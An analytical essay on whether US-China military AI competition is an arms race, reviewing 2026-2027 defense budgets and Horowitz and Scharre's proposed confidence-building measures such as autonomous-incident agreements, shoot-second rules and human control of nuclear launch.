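Scharre's article itself contains much of the case against his argument. Biologists use "arms race" to describe species, such as predator and prey, that keep adapting to each other without either getting ahead. Scharre concedes that an "arms race in speed" between militaries would fit this sense, though not the traditional one in security studies. But the biological sense is close to what many people fear when they talk about an arms race. Spending is also a poor measure of such a race. Removing a human approval step from a targeting system might cost almost nothing, and a rival could respond just as cheaply. Two countries could therefore move much closer to hyperwar with no visible change in their budgets.

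A different argument concerns civilian AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, the belief spread among American policymakers that artificial general intelligence was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If that belief is right, private labs will decide the contest, so the Pentagon's AI budget is a poor measure of it.

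In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre argued that adoption matters more than invention. He estimated that the American military was five to ten years behind the best available AI, and said a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese labs therefore "means nothing". His argument is convincing for tanks and ships, which take years to change, but weaker for cyber operations, where a government could use a new model soon after getting it.

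### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

In the same interview, Scharre said the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He cited Bloomberg's work again, this time to say that AI made up about 1 percent of the defense budget, and added, "That's not even a priority."

Four months later, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request included up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The group had received $225.9 million for 2026. Much of that increase may be relabeling, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned efforts together for the first time. The total request for drones and defenses against them is a better guide to the increase. It was more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk put the request for AI and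 joint command and control at $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for a multiyear "sovereign AI arsenal". The $58.5 billion is about 4 percent of the Pentagon's whole request, though the category is wider than the research Bloomberg counted in 2020.

The whole request came to $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That growth is far above Wallace's 10 percent threshold. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", about a tenth of the entire 2026 budget. If all of it were new money, it could have met the threshold almost by itself.

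But most of the new drone money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. By late November, Senator Chris Coons was saying that Congress had run out of time for it and that the final total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the DAWG's work. The $6.2 billion is about 0.6 percent of the bill, which also funds some drones under other headings.

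A total near $1 trillion would be roughly level with 2026, but about $150 billion of the 2026 figure was one-time money. Excluding that money, the regular budget would grow by more than 10 percent before inflation, mostly for things other than AI. The Senate bill has $47.2 billion for munitions and $42 billion for ships.

The motive is also mixed. The Pentagon announced Replicator, the drone program that the DAWG absorbed, as a counter to China, according to Defense One (2026). But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and cites the low munitions stocks that American operations in 2026 exposed.

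China publishes no figure for military AI. Its official defense budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below the level of an arms race. By that definition, Scharre's conclusion still holds, though the case for it is weaker than in 2021. If Congress funds drones at the level the Pentagon requested, and China does something similar, the conclusion will be hard to defend for drones.

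### How officials talk now

Scharre's advice about language has had little visible effect. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) notes that the secretary referred to "the AI arms race" as a settled fact in a passage on system architecture. The Energy Department has called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. In December 2025 CNAS itself posted a Defense One interview with Scharre under the title *Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race*.

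The US and Chinese governments still talk to each other despite claims that they are in a race. In November 2026, Liu and Widder wrote in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to continue their dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

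## Confidence-building measures for military AI

In January 2021, five months before Scharre's arms race article, Scharre and Horowitz published a list of possible confidence-building measures for military AI in a CNAS paper, *AI and International Stability*. They offered the measures as preliminary ideas to examine, described the drawbacks of each, and said they were not advocating any of them. They have since backed some of these measures. In March 2021 Scharre called a public promise to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions a "bare minimum", and in 2026 Horowitz was still proposing an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems.

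### Machines in a crisis

The paper warns, as Scharre does, about war at machine speed and rivals who skimp on testing. It also describes some dangers that remain even when a system has passed its tests.

A commander can tell a ship's captain to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and the captain will work out what that means when a foreign boat comes too close. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system could interpret such an order, so commanders would have to set a machine's responses in advance, for situations they could not fully foresee. Language models now follow loosely worded instructions far better than anything available in 2021, which weakens this point. But crises are rare, so developers still have little data for training or testing systems to handle them.

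Autonomous drones may also be impossible to recall. Militaries want drones that can keep operating when they lose radio contact, but leaders cannot stop a drone they have lost contact with, so it could go on attacking after a ceasefire. Similar problems occurred before computers. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

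Finally, when a machine fires, the other side may not know whether anyone meant it to. Governments have the same doubt about human crews, but a government can put a captain on trial to show that it never ordered the shot. It has no equally convincing way to show this when software fires. Drones already cause such disputes. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019.

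### Norms, talks and a code of conduct

The broadest measures in the paper are ways for states to start talking and to set expectations:

- Governments can publish norms for military AI, as the Pentagon did in 2020 when it adopted principles such as traceability and reliability. Officials can then cite the principles when they argue for caution. If a state's conduct contradicts its principles, however, it loses credibility and may discredit the norm too.
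- Experts from rival countries can hold unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues. These commit governments to nothing, which makes them easy to arrange but limits what they can achieve.
- Militaries can talk directly. A navy could ask in private how a rival's new drone will behave. Such talks are hardest to arrange when mistrust is high, which is when both sides most need them.
- States can agree on a code of conduct without a treaty. Negotiators may fall out over details and set up competing forums, as they did on cyber operations. A state that holds back because of the code is also exposed if a rival cheats.

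Scharre had some direct evidence that Chinese experts share these concerns. In the audience discussion at a March 2021 panel, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), he said he had taken part in Track II dialogues with Chinese military experts for almost two years. He said the Chinese experts talked less about law and ethics than Americans did and were skeptical of binding limits. But they cared a great deal about keeping human control, since an authoritarian government also wants weapons it can control. Experts who attend such meetings may not be typical of the Chinese military.

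### Better testing and the fear of helping a rival

Several measures aim to reduce the pressure to rush. Leaders could publicly stress that AI systems need thorough testing. Governments could describe their testing procedures without revealing the results, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of weapons but keeps its own reviews secret. They could agree on international testing standards or share civilian research on AI safety. Horowitz and Scharre compare shared research to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

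Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also wanted more candor. She asked at the March panel why officials did not say openly that machine learning was unreliable where mistakes have serious consequences, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Horowitz thought the Pentagon understood this better than outsiders believed, and pointed to how little risky AI it had deployed. But the message Scharre heard from senior Pentagon leaders was to "jam your foot on the accelerator."

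The main objection to these measures is that a rival who learns to test its AI properly will have better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre accept that this could happen. They say each country would have to weigh whether an effective enemy system or an accident-prone one is more dangerous, but they don't answer the question themselves.

Whether to share testing methods with a rival probably depends on which failures the testing prevents. If a rival's drone cannot find its target, the fault mostly hurts the rival, and there is little reason to help fix it. If the drone ignores an order to return or mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, the fault could start a war that neither side wants. States could therefore share methods for testing recall functions and keep their work on target recognition to themselves. The two kinds of failure overlap, since a drone that can tell fishing boats from warships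 is also better at finding warships. A military may also deploy more drones once it trusts them.

Toner cited the Cold War precedent of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. The United States developed them and, she said, gave the technology to the Soviet Union because both sides were safer if rogue officers could not launch. Such a lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that an equivalent for AI may be the easiest kind of measure to agree on, but that nobody yet knows how it would work technically. The objection is therefore strong against sharing technical test methods but weak against describing procedures, especially since Scharre thought Chinese experts already knew much more about American work than Americans knew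 about Chinese work.

### Two uncrewed boats in disputed waters

The paper's most developed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Suppose countries A and B claim the same reef and each sends an autonomous patrol boat there. A's boat is programmed to hold its course, and B's is programmed to block intruders. B's boat closes to 200 meters, A's boat classifies the approach as an attack and opens fire, and B's government has to decide quickly whether A has started a war.

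Under the agreement, A and B would tell each other beforehand that the boats would be in the area. Horowitz and Scharre leave most of the rules of the road for the encounter to negotiators, but the boats might have to stay 1,000 meters apart, give way in a fixed order and never fire first. If something still went wrong, officers could use a hotline at once and review the incident together later.

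B cannot inspect the software on A's boat. Even if A handed over a copy, A could install a different version the next day. Reading the software would not help much, because a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers and, as Toner told the CNAS audience, people cannot tell from them why it acts as it does. But B's radar can measure how far away A's boat stays, and its cameras can record who fired first. B can therefore check a rule about distance, but not a rule that only humans may choose targets, because an autonomous boat and a remotely piloted one look the same from outside.

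Watching A's boat behave correctly in a hundred encounters does not prove that it will do so in the next one, particularly in a crisis unlike any before it. Toner mentioned research on ways to verify one property of a system without exposing the rest, much as a sniffer dog checks a suitcase without anyone opening it, but she expected that work to take years. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued at the CNAS panel that states should not wait until they can verify everything before reducing risks, and an agreement based on visible behavior fits that advice.

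Horowitz and Scharre call the rule against firing first a "shoot-second posture". If both boats follow it and neither makes a mistake, nobody fires. One country could adopt the rule alone by announcing that its boats will shoot back if attacked. An attacker then has a reason to hold its fire, if it expects the boat or other forces nearby to do damage in return.

The rule is hard to sustain when shooting first gives an advantage. If B's boat can sink A's before A's can respond, and B doubts that A would retaliate by other means, B has an incentive to break the rule. Submarines created a similar problem in the First World War. The old law of naval warfare required a warship to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew, but a submarine that surfaced to do so exposed itself to attack. Breaking the law gave too great an advantage, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

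The rule can also fail when nobody cheats. Suppose A's boat mistakes a flare for gunfire and shoots back. B's boat is now actually under fire, so it shoots too, and both boats have followed their instructions. If each boat makes that mistake once in 10,000 encounters, and such boats meet 1,000 times a year, a false alarm will occur about once every five years. Negotiators could lower the risk by requiring a boat to retreat before it returns fire, or to wait for a human to confirm the attack, though the boat could be lost while it waits, and confirmation requires a working radio link.

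A ban on firing first also doesn't cover ramming or seizure. In the India-China clashes of 2020, the restraint on firearms mostly held, but people still died. This suggests a simple, visible rule can survive a violent encounter. However, the soldiers could tell pushing from shooting, and a boat's software would need to make such distinctions reliably.

The record of naval agreements is mixed. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The United States and China signed agreements on maritime and air safety in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. One likely reason is that close maneuvers in the South China Sea are partly a way to contest who may operate there, so the side making them does not see them purely as accidents to avoid. There was still some Chinese interest in the model. In February 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo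 of the People's Liberation Army cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures that would include military AI.

Two other measures could support an incidents agreement. Militaries could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. But a military could use false markings, and even accurate markings could mislead observers who misunderstood what the vehicle could do. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarized zones or airliner routes. The most dangerous areas are often disputed, though, and a government may fear that staying out will weaken its claim.

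### Nuclear launch and automatic retaliation

Horowitz and Scharre discuss an agreement that humans must control every decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The purpose is to prevent a malfunction from starting a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, a human check that an automatic launch system would have lacked.

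The objection is that automatic retaliation could sometimes make war less likely. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them may launch on an uncertain warning. If they know retaliation will follow even after their deaths, they can wait.

This is a real benefit, but a country may be able to get it without full automation. In most accounts that Horowitz describes, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff did not respond after an attack, so people would still have carried out the final launch. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Delegating authority to officers in advance is also dangerous, but it leaves someone who can question the sensor data.

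A harder problem is that the states most tempted to automate their nuclear weapons may not sign an agreement to keep them under human control. Horowitz argues that states confident that their weapons would survive a first strike have little reason to automate, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. The agreement would then mostly bind states that had no plans to break it. Horowitz and Scharre see an advantage in this, because a country that wants human control for its own reasons loses little if another cheats. But an agreement that mostly binds such countries would do less to prevent the most dangerous systems.

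The paper's other nuclear measure would ban uncrewed bombers, submarines and other reusable launch platforms that carry nuclear weapons. As far as the authors knew, no country had any, so a ban would be easier to accept than giving up existing weapons. The main drawback is that some states may want platforms that can stay hidden at sea or in the air for long periods. The proposal also exempts one-way weapons such as missiles and torpedoes, so it might not cover Russia's Poseidon, which Horowitz describes as more a torpedo than a platform. Poseidon could in theory wait off a foreign coast for years.

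### What governments took up

The paper's best-documented influence is on the National Security Commission on AI. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. It also recommended talks with both countries on AI and stability. At the CNAS panel that week, Horowitz said he was pleased that the commission had taken up some of the paper's ideas, but noted that it had done its own research. He and Scharre had both advised the commission, so their ideas could have reached it directly, and it is unclear how much the paper itself influenced the report.

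In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS examined arms control, which the 2021 paper had set aside. They concluded that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but limits on particular uses might work. Success would depend on whether a weapon's military value outweighed the horror it caused, and on practical matters such as whether states could tell if others were complying.

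From 2022 to 2024 Horowitz worked at the Pentagon, where he directed the office for policy on emerging capabilities. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which set out nonbinding principles on matters such as testing, legal review and the ability to switch systems off. Horowitz calls it an existing confidence-building measure and says that sixty countries have endorsed it. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The declaration closely resembles the code of conduct in the paper, and Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper, held a relevant post at the time, but this does not show that the paper led to the declaration. The first version also included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, which was absent from the text that other countries endorsed in November 2023.

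In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement matches the paper's first nuclear measure, but the idea was already common. The head of the Pentagon's AI center had rejected automatic retaliation in 2019, and the United States, Britain and France had jointly committed to human control in 2022.

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Its proceedings, published in 2023, proposed hotlines, incident reports, joint safety exercises and shared evaluations. These measures resemble those in the CNAS paper and draw on the same Cold War examples. The main difference is that companies would have to take part, because they build most of the models.

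### Talks in 2026

The United States and China went further in September 2026, when they agreed after a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both steps resemble the military talks and hotline that Horowitz and Scharre discussed. But the Chinese statement gave few details, and neither step sets rules for how autonomous boats or aircraft should behave.

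Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new understanding in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If one of the boats at the reef returned fire without human approval, it would break the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

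Broader international efforts lost support from the United States and China. More than 50 countries endorsed the declaration from a 2023 summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the one from a second summit in Seoul in 2024. The declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, had 40 endorsements at first, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later reached 45 but did not include the United States or China. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some delegates blamed countries' reluctance to sign on tension between Washington and its European allies. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

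The United Nations held its first meeting on military AI as a whole in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta's *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) traces it to a 2024 General Assembly resolution that asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. A second resolution, in December 2025, set up the meeting to discuss the resulting report. The meeting was an informal exchange, so Vignard's 2021 judgment that binding UN rules were unlikely still looks right. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), by GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, argues that the talks could grow into a single permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make norms together will make this difficult.
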